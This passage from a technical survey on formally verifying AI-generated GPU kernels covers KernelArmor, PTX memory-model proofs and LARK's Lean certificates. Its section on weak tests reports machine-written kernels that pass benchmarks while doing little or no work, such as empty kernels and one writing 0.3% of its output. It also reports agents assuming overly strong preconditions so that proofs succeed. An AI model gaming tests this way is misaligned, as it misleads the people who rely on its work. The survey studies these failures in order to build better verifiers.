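Permissions also work for some of the new features. A kernel can start an asynchronous copy into shared memory and do other work while the copy runs. In KernelArmor, the copy keeps the permission for its destination until the thread waits for it to finish, so a thread that reads the data too early fails the check. For calls to NVIDIA's libraries, KernelArmor checks only that the buffers have the right size, layout and alignment, and assumes that the library is correct.

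On collections of known bugs, KernelArmor found all 56 memory errors, while NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer, which checks kernels as they run, found 20. KernelArmor also found all 14 races between threads of a single launch and raised no false alarms on four correct kernels. It doesn't analyse races that involve other launches, the CPU or a second GPU, and it missed nine of these.

### What KernelArmor found in 740 programs

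The main experiment covered 740 implementations with 1,370 kernels. Each implementation includes host code and one or more kernels.

| Collection | Implementations | Verified | Potential bug | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOL-ExecBench (production and emerging AI workloads) | 64 | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Optimized CUDA (production-grade kernels) | 28 | 25 | 3 | 0 |
| KernelBench (generated kernels) | 648 | 48 | 540 | 60 |
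| Total | 740 | 84 (11.4%) | 582 (78.6%) | 74 (10.0%) |

KernelBench accounts for 540 of the 582 potential bugs. KernelArmor verified 7% of the KernelBench programs but 89% of the optimized programs. The models' fees averaged $3.58 per implementation, or $2.26 per kernel, which is cheap compared with an expert's time. On the 100 older kernels from the ProofWright study, KernelArmor verified 89 and reported potential overflows in 10.

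Integer overflow was the main problem in 311 of the 582 cases. One kernel takes the maximum over small regions of an image and finds its image with this expression, in which b is the number of the image in the batch and C is the number of channels:

```
x + (int64)(b*C + c) * H * W
```

The programmer intended to calculate in 64 bits, but the program converts to 64 bits only after computing b*C + c in 32 bits. KernelArmor's counterexample is b = 65,536, C = 32,768 and c = 0. The product b*C is 2¹⁶ · 2¹⁵ = 2³¹ = 2,147,483,648, one more than the largest signed 32-bit integer. It typically wraps around to −2,147,483,648, so the kernel reads far before the start of the array.

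The proof fails because of a real bug, but few users will see it. An input with these dimensions has more than 2 billion channel images. At 32 × 32 pixels and 4 bytes per pixel, it would take about 8.8 terabytes, far more than any GPU's memory. It would fit only if each image had a handful of pixels. Other overflows are easier to trigger. Host code often computes the number of blocks as (n + 255) / 256, which overflows a signed 32-bit integer once n exceeds 2,147,483,392. An array of that many 4-byte numbers takes 8.6 gigabytes, which fits on a current data-centre GPU.

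Another 175 cases concerned alignment, and these don't need large inputs. In PyTorch, a program can pass part of an array, such as `x[1:]`, without copying it. If x starts at a multiple of 16 and holds 4-byte numbers, this part starts 4 bytes later, and a kernel that loads 16 bytes at a time violates the alignment rule. The remaining 96 cases include null pointers, invalid pointers and races. In one race, a kernel reads cache entries and then sets them to zero. If the input lists the same cache position twice, even if it lists nothing else, two blocks work on the same entry, and one may clear it before the other has read it.

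The 78.6% is therefore the share of implementations that accept at least one input for which KernelArmor found a violation, not an estimate of how often these programs fail in practice. This share is still the relevant measure for a consumer who runs strangers' code, because an attacker can choose an input that no ordinary user would. The consumer can also prevent many of these violations without changing the kernel, by having the host code reject sizes and alignments that the proof doesn't cover.

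### Putting the verifier inside the optimization loop

KernelArmor was most useful while an agent was still writing the kernel. Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 replace PyTorch operations with CUDA kernels and improve them over eight rounds. They chose 11 tasks from KernelBench and ran each seven times, for 77 runs. A new kernel replaced the current best only if it gave correct results on the tests, ran faster and passed KernelArmor. The agent saw the reason for each rejection. In a second set of 77 runs, the agent worked without KernelArmor.

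All 77 runs with KernelArmor ended with a verified kernel, and their average speedup was 99% of that of the unconstrained runs. KernelArmor could verify the final kernel in only 12 of the unconstrained runs. None of the faults it reported in the others appears at the sizes that the benchmark tests. Searching the unconstrained runs afterwards for any verified kernel would have been a poor substitute, because it finds one in only 31 runs, and that kernel is often slow. For layer normalization, the median speedup was 1.7 times with this search and 8.3 times when KernelArmor was used during the run.

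Making the kernels safe slowed them only slightly because the repairs added little computation. The agent switched some calculations to 64 bits, added a slower path for misaligned arrays, or had the program check whether input and output overlap. In one run, KernelArmor rejected a kernel that was 6.4 times as fast as PyTorch because a product overflowed at a batch size of 2²⁷. The agent kept the design and fixed the overflow in the next round.

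The verifier's own limits were a bigger drawback. In 13 runs, KernelArmor rejected a kernel that was more than 1% faster than the final one. In 9 of these, the fastest such kernel had no reported bug, but VerCors couldn't complete the proof or the kernel used an unsupported library setting. In early trials of two matrix multiplication tasks, the agent avoided library calls because it assumed that KernelArmor couldn't handle them, and it achieved speedups of only 2.2 to 2.6 times. Adding one sentence to the prompt to explain that KernelArmor checks such calls raised this to about 21.5 times. The median check took 12 minutes, and a typical run spent 1.45 hours on checks.

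### Who chooses the precondition

In Necula and Lee's system, the consumer wrote the precondition, but in ProofWright and KernelArmor an agent proposes it, and a proof can succeed because the precondition assumes too much. For example, if an agent adds the precondition that x and y have at least 1,024 cells, VerCors can verify the doubling kernel from the start of this section even with its guard removed. The theorem is true, but it doesn't apply to a consumer whose arrays have 1,000 cells. A contradictory precondition is worse, because no input can satisfy it and every kernel is therefore trivially safe under it.

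Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues asked their agent for the weakest precondition that makes the kernel safe. They ruled out trivially contradictory preconditions but did not confirm that the rest were the weakest. The agent often fixed the number of threads per block, for example at 256, to make the proof easier. KernelArmor's guard compares only the code, so it doesn't address this problem either. KernelArmor does use the host code, when available, to relate the precondition to the real launch. In the optimization loop, the prompt also called for kernels that are safe on every input the host code accepts. This is the right standard for a consumer, provided that VerCors also checks the host code or the consumer writes it.

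The consumer also has to trust much more software than in the original design. VerCors rewrites the annotated program in about eighty steps for another verifier, Viper, which relies on Z3. KernelArmor puts its own parser in front and modifies Viper's proof engine. Its changes to VerCors alone are almost eight times as long as the trusted part of the Princeton checker. The proof covers only the CUDA source code, so the consumer also has to trust the compiler, as well as VerCors's simplified model of how GPU memory behaves.

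The annotations can serve as a certificate, since they contain the invariants and permissions that are hard to find. But the solver still has to work out the logical steps, so a consumer who doesn't trust the producer's verdict has to run VerCors again. KernelArmor's figures suggest that a run takes roughly 100 to 140 seconds per implementation, compared with a few milliseconds to check a packet filter's proof. The 17 unstable cases in the ProofWright study suggest that this second run could also reject a safe kernel.

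## Which machine the proof is about: PTX, the memory model and the final binary

VerCors checks CUDA source code, whereas Necula and Lee proved theorems about machine code, so they didn't have to trust a compiler. Their model of the Alpha processor could be short because it had only one thread and a memory in which each load returned the last value stored at its address.

A GPU is much harder to model. Thousands of threads run at once, and their stores may become visible to different threads in different orders, so "the last value stored" has no single meaning. Asynchronous copies move data while the thread that started them keeps running. Tensor cores can access memory through separate paths. In addition, the chip executes SASS, which NVIDIA's closed-source translator, ptxas, makes from the documented PTX.

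### Which write a load may read

A large NVIDIA GPU has over a hundred processors, each with its own first-level cache. Yang explains in *GPU Memory Consistency Model* that the order in which instructions run does not determine what a load returns. Even if thread B loads x after thread A has stored to it, B can get the old value, because the new one may not have left A's processor yet.

*A Formal Analysis of the NVIDIA PTX Memory Consistency Model* (Lustig, Sahasrabuddhe and Giroux, 2019) formalizes PTX's memory model. The model treats a program run as a set of reads and writes that must satisfy conditions called axioms, and it doesn't describe caches or queues. A load may return the value of any write to its address unless that would violate an axiom.

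Koska and colleagues illustrate this with two threads of one block and a cell x that starts at 0:

```
if thread 0:  x = 1        write W
barrier
if thread 1:  r = x        read R
```

R has two possible sources: W, and an imaginary write W₀ that gives x its initial value. The model rules out W₀ with these relations:

- *Program order* follows each thread through its own instructions. It puts W before thread 0's arrival at the barrier, and thread 1's return from the barrier before R.
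- *Synchronizes-with* connects different threads. Thread 0's arrival synchronizes with thread 1's return.
- *Base causality order* chains these links together, so W comes before R. *Causality order* builds on it, with extra rules for atomic operations and for unusual paths to memory.
- *Coherence order* ranks the writes to one location. Here W₀ comes before W.
- *Reads-from* connects a write to each read that returns its value.
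- *From-read* connects a read to every write that comes after its source in coherence order.

If R read from W₀, the from-read relation would put R before W. The causality axiom forbids this because causality order puts W before R. R must therefore read from W, so r is 1.

Without the barrier, nothing synchronizes the threads, so W and R are in a data race and r can be 0 or 1. According to NVIDIA's *PTX ISA, Release 8.8*, the axioms still apply to a program with such a race if the two accesses cover exactly the same bytes. If a program contains a race between accesses that overlap only partly, the axioms do not apply to it at all.

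Threads in different blocks can't share an ordinary barrier, so they communicate through flags. One thread writes its data, executes a *fence* (an instruction that orders memory accesses) and sets a flag. The other thread reads the flag, executes a fence and reads the data. If it sees the flag set, it must also see the data the first thread wrote.

Each of these synchronizing operations has a *scope*: the block, a cluster of blocks, the GPU or the whole system. Two operations in different threads are guaranteed to work together correctly only if each one's scope includes the other's thread. NVIDIA calls such a pair *morally strong* if both also use the same path to memory and, when they are memory accesses, cover the same bytes. In one of NVIDIA's examples, two threads in different blocks each use an atomic instruction to add 1 to a cell that contains 0. One instruction has GPU scope but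 the other has only block scope, so the additions are not guaranteed to be atomic with respect to each other, and the cell can end up as 1. A proof that used a simpler model, in which every atomic instruction is atomic for all threads, would wrongly conclude that the result is 2.

### Several paths to the same memory

Some hardware units read memory through special caches that the GPU doesn't keep consistent with the ordinary ones. *Mixed-Proxy Extensions for the NVIDIA PTX Memory Consistency Model* (Lustig, Cooksey and Giroux, 2022) gives an example in which a single thread stores 42 through an ordinary address, executes an ordinary fence, and loads the same memory through the constant cache. The load can still return the old value, because the constant cache may hold an outdated copy or the load may reach the second-level cache before the store does.

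They therefore labelled every memory access with a *proxy* for the path it takes. An access through one proxy is ordered before an access through another only if a matching *proxy fence* sits between them. The fence must also be in the right block. If block 0 stores the 42 and block 1 loads it through its own constant cache, a proxy fence in block 0 does not help, because it cannot clear another processor's cache.

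NVIDIA could have kept all the caches coherent instead, but judged that this would reduce performance too much and take too much power, chip area and design work. This decision moved the complexity into the programming model, so anyone who proves a kernel correct has to account for it. PTX now also has an asynchronous proxy, which bulk copies and the tensor cores of recent GPUs use, according to Yang.

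The formal model belongs to the trusted computing base, as the Princeton group's description of the Sparc did. Lustig, Sahasrabuddhe and Giroux proved in Coq that a fixed translation of C++'s atomic operations into PTX is correct under the model, and NVIDIA's *Atomics Application Binary Interface* cites this proof. The proof does not show that the model describes the chips. *Towards Unified Analysis of GPU Consistency* (Tong, Gavrilenko and colleagues, 2024) reports two bugs in the original memory models for PTX and Vulkan, a graphics and computing interface, found when both were translated into a verification tool. NVIDIA automatically generated small test programs for the proxy rules, but the number of cases grew so fast that six instructions was the practical limit.

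### Earlier models in Coq

The axioms specify whether a finished set of reads and writes is allowed. They don't describe how a program with branches and loops produces that set, so they are hard to apply directly to a kernel.

In *CUDA au Coq* (2019), Ferrell, Duan and Hamlen defined in Coq what each PTX instruction does, so that a proof could refer to the compiled PTX and not depend on the CUDA compiler. They used their prototype to validate some realistic programs.

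VeriCUDA, an experimental tool formerly called Cuq, builds on the 2019 memory model. Somani's *Verifying CUDA Kernels in Coq with Rust MIR (Introducing VeriCUDA)* describes how the programmer writes a kernel in safe Rust and the tool translates an intermediate form from the Rust compiler into Coq definitions that fit the model. Even with a proof about these definitions, the consumer must still trust the tool's translation and the rest of the Rust compiler.

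### An oracle for every value a thread reads

Koska and colleagues combine step-by-step execution with the memory axioms. They first let each thread run alone. Its state consists of its program position, its registers, and a count of the values it has received from outside. Arithmetic and branches depend only on this state. When the thread reads from memory, it takes the next value from an *oracle*, an arbitrary sequence of values. The model records each read, write and barrier arrival as an event.

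An *execution* consists of an oracle for every thread and the events that result. It is *consistent* if one can choose a source for each read, an order for the writes, and a matching of barrier arrivals with returns so that:

1. each read's oracle value equals the value that its source wrote;
2. the memory axioms hold;
3. barriers, copies and other synchronization follow their own rules.

In the barrier example, the oracle could give thread 1 any value for x, say 7. That execution is inconsistent because no write stored 7. The causality axiom excludes 0, so only executions with r = 1 remain. Because a thread's oracle determines its path, the method also works when a branch or the number of loop iterations depends on a loaded value.

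The same scheme covers asynchronous operations. The reads and writes of a background copy are in the set of events but not in the program order of the thread that started the copy. Later reads are guaranteed to return the copied data only after a wait for the copy to finish. The results of a Hopper tensor-core multiplication also come from the oracle, and the model requires them to equal the matrix product only if the kernel follows PTX's synchronization rules for the operation. If the kernel lacks a wait, the results remain arbitrary, so no proof can rely on them.

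The correctness theorem covers *complete* executions, in which every thread has exited. It guarantees that, for every launch that meets the precondition, at least one consistent, complete execution exists and every such execution leaves the right output in memory. The model defines the output by adding imaginary reads of every allocated byte after the kernel ends.

The second part guards against mistakes in the model. If a wrong rule excluded every complete execution, the first part would be true of any kernel, even an incorrect one. For each kernel, Koska and colleagues also give a concrete launch that meets the precondition, which shows that the precondition is not contradictory.

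### Two blocks that share a work counter

Some programs combine many steps of a model's computation into one long launch, a *megakernel*, whose blocks take jobs from a shared counter. Koska and colleagues prove a minimal version correct. It has two blocks of one thread each and three cells in global memory: a counter c that starts at 0, and outputs x and y. In simplified form, both threads run:

```
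ticket = atomic_add(c, 1)      returns the old value of c
if ticket == 0: x = 1
if ticket == 1: y = 2
```

The theorem states that the run ends with x = 1, y = 2 and c = 2. At first the oracles may supply any tickets. If both were 0, both threads would write x and neither would write y. The proof excludes this as follows:

1. In a complete execution, each thread has added to c exactly once, and nothing else in the kernel writes to c.
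2. Both additions have GPU scope, so they are morally strong and coherence order puts one before the other. Call them A and B, in that order.
3. A cannot read its own write or the later write by B. It must read the initial 0, and it writes 1.
4. B cannot read its own write either. It also cannot read the initial 0, because the atomicity axiom forbids it to skip A's write. It must read 1, and it writes 2.
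5. The tickets are therefore 0 and 1. One thread writes x = 1, and the other writes y = 2.
6. The end of the kernel comes after all these writes and before the imaginary reads, which return 1, 2 and 2.

The proof holds regardless of which block gets which ticket, but it depends on the scope of the additions. If they had only block scope, step 2 would fail, and both threads could receive ticket 0.

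### Half of the proof lines for one kernel

Koska and colleagues verified seven programs, one of which consists of three successive kernels:

| Program | PTX instructions | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|
| αx + β for each element of an array | 18 | 1,077 |
| Matrix multiplication, one thread per result | 42 | 1,923 |
| Matrix multiplication on Ampere tensor cores | 94 | 5,418 |
| Matrix multiplication on Hopper tensor cores | 98 | 16,973 |
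| FlashAttention, one thread per result | 67 | 2,045 |
| Mixture-of-experts layer, three launches | 120 | 5,722 |
| Work counter | 15 | 876 |
| Total | 454 | 34,034 |

The tensor-core kernels for Ampere and Hopper, two successive generations of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, are almost equally long, but the Hopper proof has three times as many lines. The Hopper kernel refills two sets of buffers and runs its matrix multiplications asynchronously, so the proof has to show that each operation finishes before another one uses its data. Fast kernels depend on this kind of overlap, so the average of 75 lines per instruction is a poor guide to how much work future proofs will take.

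The consumer has to trust the Lean model of PTX, which has 2,629 lines of definitions, as well as Lean's core and each kernel's specification and precondition. The PTX model alone is almost as long as the whole trusted part of the Princeton checker. AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, helped write both the PTX model and the proofs. Koska and colleagues carefully reviewed the PTX model themselves, which was necessary because Lean can't detect a definition that misdescribes PTX.

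They wrote the PTX by hand and kept it simple, because compilers rearrange arithmetic in ways that would make the proofs harder. The model covers 81 instruction forms and omits the tensor-core instructions of Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. It also omits loads through the read-only cache, which NVIDIA's memory model excludes. It treats floating-point values as real numbers, so it cannot handle kernels that manipulate the individual bits of those values, as some fast approximations of the exponential function do.

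### Undefined behaviour before and after compilation

The theorem assumes that a kernel never triggers *undefined behaviour*, meaning an operation for which PTX guarantees nothing, such as a misaligned access. Necula and Lee proved only that a program was safe. Koska and colleagues prove that a kernel's result is correct, but they assume this part of safety.

One might try to prove the assumption by showing that no consistent execution reaches an undefined operation. They give an example in which this fails. Both x and y start at 0:

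```
thread 0:                         thread 1:
  r1 = x                            r2 = y
  if r1 == 1: undefined             x = r2
  y = 1
```

Thread 0 reaches the undefined operation only if it reads 1 from x. Thread 1 writes 1 to x only if it has read 1 from y, and thread 0 writes 1 to y after the point where the undefined operation would occur. If the execution stops just before the undefined operation, y is still 0, so the kernel looks safe.

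But ptxas may move `y = 1` to the top of thread 0, because the value is a constant. Thread 1 can then read 1 and copy it to x, and thread 0 can load it and reach the undefined operation. A correct test would have to consider instructions that come after the undefined one in the PTX, but exclude those that could not have run earlier. Otherwise, an undefined operation could count as its own cause. Koska and colleagues leave the assumption unproved because they have no precise description of the rearrangements ptxas may make.

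### Values out of thin air

Compilers cause a similar difficulty in the memory model itself. Suppose x and y start at 0 and two threads copy them in opposite directions:

```
thread 0:                         thread 1:
  r1 = x                            r2 = y
  y = r1                            x = r2
```

Suppose both loads return 42. Each thread then stores 42, the value the other thread loaded. Every read has a source, and the ordering axioms don't exclude the result, although each thread got its 42 only from the other. NVIDIA's memory model therefore has a separate *no-thin-air* axiom, which forbids values that depend on themselves.

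Applying this axiom requires knowing which stores really depend on which loads. If thread 0 stored r1 · 0 instead, the stored value would still be computed from r1, but it would always be 0. The compiler could therefore drop the multiplication and store 0 before the load. A proof would have to show that no such optimization can remove the dependence.

Koska and colleagues leave the axiom out. This is safe because their model then allows more executions than PTX does, so a theorem about all of them also covers the real ones. They could not verify a kernel that needs the axiom, but none of theirs does. Lustig, Sahasrabuddhe and Giroux listed the issue as an open theoretical problem in 2019. NVIDIA's *Memory Model* for Tile IR, a newer intermediate language for kernels that work on tiles, has no formal axiom for it and states only informally that such values will not appear.

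### Kernels that hang and compilers that err

The theorem doesn't show that a kernel finishes. A thread waiting for a flag loops until another thread sets it, and the model doesn't guarantee that this ever happens. Even if one execution completes, others may run forever. Koska and colleagues consider a stuck kernel less serious than a wrong result, since a timeout can detect it and restart the job from a saved state, while a silent error can spoil a whole training run. That is reasonable for training, but a cluster that runs strangers' code also has to limit how long a kernel can occupy the GPU.

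The theorem also assumes that ptxas and the chip implement PTX correctly. A user's post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Miscompilation of indirect call with an explicitly specified list of call targets*, describes a translation error that let the functions a kernel called overwrite registers the kernel was still using. A proof about the PTX would remain valid, but the chip would compute something else.

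Outsiders can look for such bugs by *fuzzing*, which means compiling random programs and checking whether this changes their behaviour. SemiAnalysis' *Finding miscompiles for fun not profit* describes an attempt to fuzz ptxas in May 2026 and explains why closed source makes this harder. A fuzzer tends to keep finding the same bug until it is fixed, and outsiders can fix it themselves only if the compiler is open source.

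### What the public knows about SASS

A proof about SASS would remove ptxas from the trusted computing base and make the two theoretical problems easier. The compiler has finished moving instructions by the time SASS exists, and according to Koska and colleagues the chip issues them in order without speculation. Examining executions up to the first undefined operation, including any memory accesses still in progress, could then be enough to rule out undefined behaviour. A dependence between two SASS instructions would be visible in the registers they use.

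Such a proof needs a description of SASS, and NVIDIA has not published one. In *EoSS*, due to appear in 2027, Avalos and Rogers still call the instruction set undocumented. As with the Sparc, the description has to cover both the encoding and the effect of each instruction. Outsiders have made more progress on the encodings than on the effects.

NVIDIA provides a disassembler, which turns SASS into readable text, but no public assembler for recent data-centre GPUs to turn that text back into machine code. *Decoding CUDA Binary* (Hayes, Hua and colleagues, 2019) decoded several generations of NVIDIA machine code. Gai (2026), in *Learning Exact NVIDIA SASS Encoders with F2 Linear Algebra*, built an assembler by learning the encoding from pairs of text and machine code. The assembler reproduced all the executable code in 3,225 binary files, about 3.4 billion bytes, without error. Gai also found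 that the disassembler sometimes prints the same text for different machine instructions, so the text can't serve as the definition of a program. In one case, the disassembler left out a modifier on an instruction that synchronizes a warp.

NVIDIA's disassembler also contains descriptions of the instructions. The DocumentSASS project captures them as text, and *Automated Instruction Encoding Synthesis for Modern GPU ISA Compression* (2026) turns this text into a machine-readable specification of each instruction's fields. Avalos and Rogers extracted specifications for seven architectures, each with between 443 and 1,239 kinds of executable instruction. Their tool can generate instructions and run them on real GPUs, so researchers can now explore by experiment what each one does.

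Experiments can confirm what an addition or a conversion returns. Zhang and colleagues test their simpler machine model, which they use for PTX, CUDA and AMD's HIP, against hardware this way. Memory ordering is harder to establish by testing, because a permitted reordering may never occur on the GPU being tested. Yang's example is a barrier for a cluster of blocks. PTX does not explicitly guarantee that this barrier orders accesses to global memory, but ptxas currently implements the barrier with a SASS fence for the whole GPU, which seems to order them. A model based on this observation could be wrong for the next GPU generation.

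A SASS proof also covers only one binary. NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* explains that an application can contain SASS for several architectures together with PTX, which the driver can translate for GPUs released later. A theorem about the PTX still applies on those GPUs, but the SASS generated for each would need a new proof.

### Evidence from the compiler or a fuller specification

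Alternatively, the compiler could supply evidence that each SASS program it produces behaves like the PTX it came from, a method called translation validation. A producer could then keep one proof about the PTX, and the consumer would check the compiler's evidence for each binary. This method needs a model of SASS too, because stating that two programs behave alike requires a formal meaning for both. Only NVIDIA can make ptxas produce such evidence, so anyone else would have to compare its input and output without knowing which steps it took.

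NVIDIA could solve the modelling problem by publishing what SASS instructions do and how they order memory accesses. It may be reluctant, because PTX is the lowest level at which it promises compatibility between generations, and public documentation might lead programmers to rely on details it wants to change. It could still document each generation separately without promising compatibility between them.

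A more modest request is for a precise definition of undefined behaviour in PTX, including what ptxas may do with a program that contains it. Producers could then prove, without a model of SASS, the assumption that Koska and colleagues had to make. The definition would not protect anyone from bugs in ptxas, but almost everyone who runs PTX on an NVIDIA GPU already trusts NVIDIA's translator and chip. For them, it would close the most important gap with the least work.

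## Proving that a kernel computes the specified function

Koska and colleagues proved that their kernels compute the right results, but they wrote those kernels by hand and kept them simple. A consumer is more likely to have a kernel that an AI agent optimized for speed, and a line of PyTorch that the kernel is supposed to replace. People usually check whether the two agree by running both on a few inputs and comparing the outputs.

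### What the usual tests accept

KernelBench's original test draws five random inputs of one fixed size. It accepts a kernel if each output differs from PyTorch's by no more than 0.01 plus 1% of the value. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) examines 2,638 machine-written Triton kernels from a public training dataset. The dataset's own pipeline had accepted and timed these kernels, but the paper finds that 1,043 of them (39.5%) are broken regardless of the tolerance chosen. KernelBench's test accepts 958 of the broken kernels.

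Most of the 39.5% comes from a single check, in which Shah and Shrestha scattered infinities and NaNs through the input. (A NaN, or "not a number", is the result of an invalid operation such as 0/0.) Of the 1,043 broken kernels, 868 handle these values differently from PyTorch, typically by returning an ordinary number where PyTorch returns a NaN. For example, a programmer might write the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0, in CUDA as `fmaxf(x, 0)`. If `x` is a NaN, `fmaxf` returns 0, while PyTorch's ReLU returns the NaN.

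Whether a kernel that hides a NaN is broken depends on its use. A NaN is often the first sign that a training run has gone wrong, and hiding it lets the run continue on bad data. A user whose inputs are always finite would not notice. Without this check, the number of broken kernels falls to 229, or 8.7%, including kernels that return different results on repeated runs. One matrix multiplication kernel returned the same piece of memory on every call, which produced its recorded 4x speedup but meant that each new result overwrote the last.

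Testing at one size hides other bugs. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, planted nine errors of a kind that language models make. One was in softmax, which turns a row of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1:

yᵢ = e^xᵢ / (e^x₀ + e^x₁ + …)

The kernel loads each row into a block whose length is a power of two. It should fill the spare places with −∞, which adds nothing to the sum because e^−∞ is 0. The faulty version fills them with 0, so each one adds e⁰, which is 1. For the row (0, 0, 0) in a block of four, the correct weights are 1/3 each, but the faulty kernel returns 1/4. A row of 256 numbers has no spare places, so a test at that size misses the error. Sarkar's wider tests, which vary the sizes and use tighter tolerances, caught all nine errors and passed all 15 correct kernels. Since Sarkar wrote the errors, the experiment doesn't show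 how common such errors are.

Some kernels pass tests while doing almost no work. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) reports that one of its own kernels had a recorded speedup of 283 times but wrote only 0.3% of its output. *RESOLVE* (Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) reports two empty kernels that had passed KernelBench's tests. Better tests would catch both cases, but no finite set of tests covers every input and every order in which the threads might run.

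### The theorem in a LARK certificate

LARK, the system that Zhang and colleagues published in November 2026, is the closest thing so far to proof-carrying code for GPUs. AI agents search for a proof that a kernel matches a PyTorch module, Lean checks it, and the consumer receives a file that can be checked again. LARK accepts kernels in PTX, CUDA and AMD's HIP. For a kernel K and a module S, the theorem is:

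for all inputs x and starting states σ: start(σ, x) ⟹ K, run from σ, finishes without a fault, and output(final state) = S(x)

The condition start(σ, x) means that each input array lies at its address in the declared layout, that the arrays are aligned and do not overlap, and that the launch has the declared number of threads. The function "output" reads the result from the declared place in memory. The theorem holds for all addresses that meet the condition and any contents of the rest of memory.

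In ProofWright, an agent could make a proof easier by assuming too much. LARK prevents this by using fixed definitions to compute start and output from the task's list of kernel arguments, the same list that the task's tests use to launch the kernel. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, for every such list whose arrays fit in memory, some state satisfies the start condition, so the theorem can't hold merely because no valid starting state exists.

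### From the kernel's text to a proof

The *machine model* is written in Lean before any kernel arrives. It is much simpler than Koska and colleagues' model because it has no axioms about memory ordering. It runs the threads one after another up to the next barrier, then continues from there. A misaligned access, a read from an undefined cell, and exceeding a preset number of steps all count as faults. Because of the step limit, LARK's theorem shows that the kernel finishes, which Koska and colleagues' theorem does not.

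A *translator* then turns the kernel's text into Lean data. If it misread an instruction, the agents would prove a theorem about a different program. A separate formatter therefore prints the data back as text, and LARK continues only if this text matches the original byte for byte. A misreading can go undetected only if the formatter has a matching error. For PTX, the formatter has 320 lines and the translator has 1,405, so this check reduces the amount of code that must be trusted.

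Running threads one at a time gives the same result as a real GPU only if their order doesn't matter. So LARK has to prove that, between one barrier and the next, no thread writes to a location that another thread reads or writes. The translator expresses the locations each thread accesses as a formula in the thread numbers and loop counters. It then generates lemmas stating this property, along with their proofs, which resemble the argument for the doubling kernel. If an address is too complicated for the translator, an agent attempts the proof. LARK rejects the kernel if any lemma remains unproved.

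The model now follows the kernel one instruction at a time, while the PyTorch module operates on whole matrices. An agent narrows this gap by *segmentation*, rewriting the long sequence of steps as nested loops. For example, the 300-line tensor-core multiplication used earlier to illustrate a missing barrier becomes an outer loop of 16 rounds, with an inner body that runs four times per round. The agent must prove that the original and rewritten forms leave the machine in the same state.

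Finally, an agent proves that the loops compute S(x). In this example, each round handles 16 columns of A and 16 rows of B. The natural invariant is that when round j begins, the running total for C[r,c] is

A[r,0]·B[0,c] + … + A[r,16j−1]·B[16j−1,c].

After 16 rounds it contains all 256 products. The steps link the real run to the one-at-a-time run, that run to the nested loops, and the loops to the PyTorch module. Lean rejects a bad segmentation or proof, so the agents' mistakes waste time but can't produce a false certificate.

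Segmentation is worth the extra proof on long kernels. When Zhang and colleagues had an agent verify a kernel for attention (a central operation in language models), it used 29% more input tokens without segmentation than with it. For two short kernels, the direct proof used fewer tokens.

### What the consumer receives and must trust

The certificate is a standalone Lean project. It contains the machine model, the kernel as data, the argument list, the step limits, the race-freedom lemmas, the two equivalence proofs, the final theorem and the list of axioms it uses. The consumer can rebuild it with the public versions of Lean and its mathematics library, and needs neither LARK nor an AI model. The following parts must still be trusted:

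- The machine model and a known theorem that race-free threads give the same result in any order. Zhang and colleagues take this theorem from the literature and don't prove it in Lean.
- The definition of each instruction. The researchers compared these definitions with real GPUs on random inputs, and discovered that they had defined the instruction for 2ˣ as eˣ.
- The Lean version of the PyTorch module. Agents help to write it, and Zhang and colleagues test it against PyTorch but do not prove it correct.
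- The definitions of start and output, and the argument list and launch size that they use.
- The formatter, a fixed pattern for recognizing barriers across the whole grid, and a table that treats certain rounded constants and approximate instructions as exact.
- Lean and its three standard axioms.

For PTX kernels, NVIDIA's translator and chip come on top of this list, and for CUDA kernels the whole compiler does.

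Nearly everything on the list is the same for every kernel, so a consumer can review it once, as with Necula and Lee's safety policy. The Lean version of the PyTorch module needs the most careful review because a mistake there leads to a valid proof about the wrong function. The consumer must also check that each certificate contains the reviewed model, since a dishonest producer could include an altered copy.

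### How many kernels the agents verified

Zhang and colleagues used the KernelCraft benchmark. Its 12 Level 1 tasks are single operations, such as softmax and matrix multiplication, and its five Level 2 tasks each combine several operations in one kernel. Each task has a fixed size. For example, the matrix multiplication task multiplies a 64 × 256 matrix by a 256 × 512 matrix. Zhang and colleagues also tried ten kernels from widely used libraries.

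| Kernels | Proof-writing model | Verified | Input tokens per verified kernel (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, PTX | GLM 5.3 | 10 of 12 | 315 |
| Level 1, PTX | GLM 5.3 Flash | 7 of 12 | 715 |
| Level 1, PTX | GPT-6 Luna | 3 of 12 | 446 |
| Level 1, PTX | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 of 12 | 148 |
| Level 2, PTX | Opus 5.5 | 5 of 5 | 107 |
| Level 2, PTX | GLM 5.3 | 1 of 5 | 72 |
| Production | GLM 5.3 and Opus 5.5 | 9 of 10 | 199 |

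Some low token counts are misleading because the weaker models verified only the easiest kernels. Most of the input comes from the agent resending the same conversation at every turn. GLM 5.3's proofs for Level 1 cost about $73 each, compared with $2.26 per kernel for KernelArmor, which checks only safety. Spending $73 is much easier to justify for a kernel that thousands of GPUs will run for months than for one that someone will use once.

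GLM 5.3 failed to verify two correct PTX kernels, a batch of matrix multiplications and a type of convolution. In both, several warps run long chains of tensor-core instructions, and the agent used up its budget before its proof covered all of them. GLM 5.3 did verify the batch kernel on AMD's hardware, where it uses a single group of 64 threads per block.

At these small sizes, the 17 verified PTX kernels run on average 5.5 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch and 2.6 times as fast as its compiler's output. On the batch of matrix multiplications, however, NVIDIA's library is 1.3 times as fast as the PTX kernel, because the library uses asynchronous instructions that LARK can't handle.

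Zhang and colleagues also planted one error in each of 42 copies of verified kernels, for example by changing an operator or removing a barrier, and LARK rejected all 42. This mainly tests the trusted parts. Lean would reject an invalid proof regardless, but an altered kernel could have received a valid proof if the model or the specification had been too loose.

### Ten production kernels, nine of them altered in meaning

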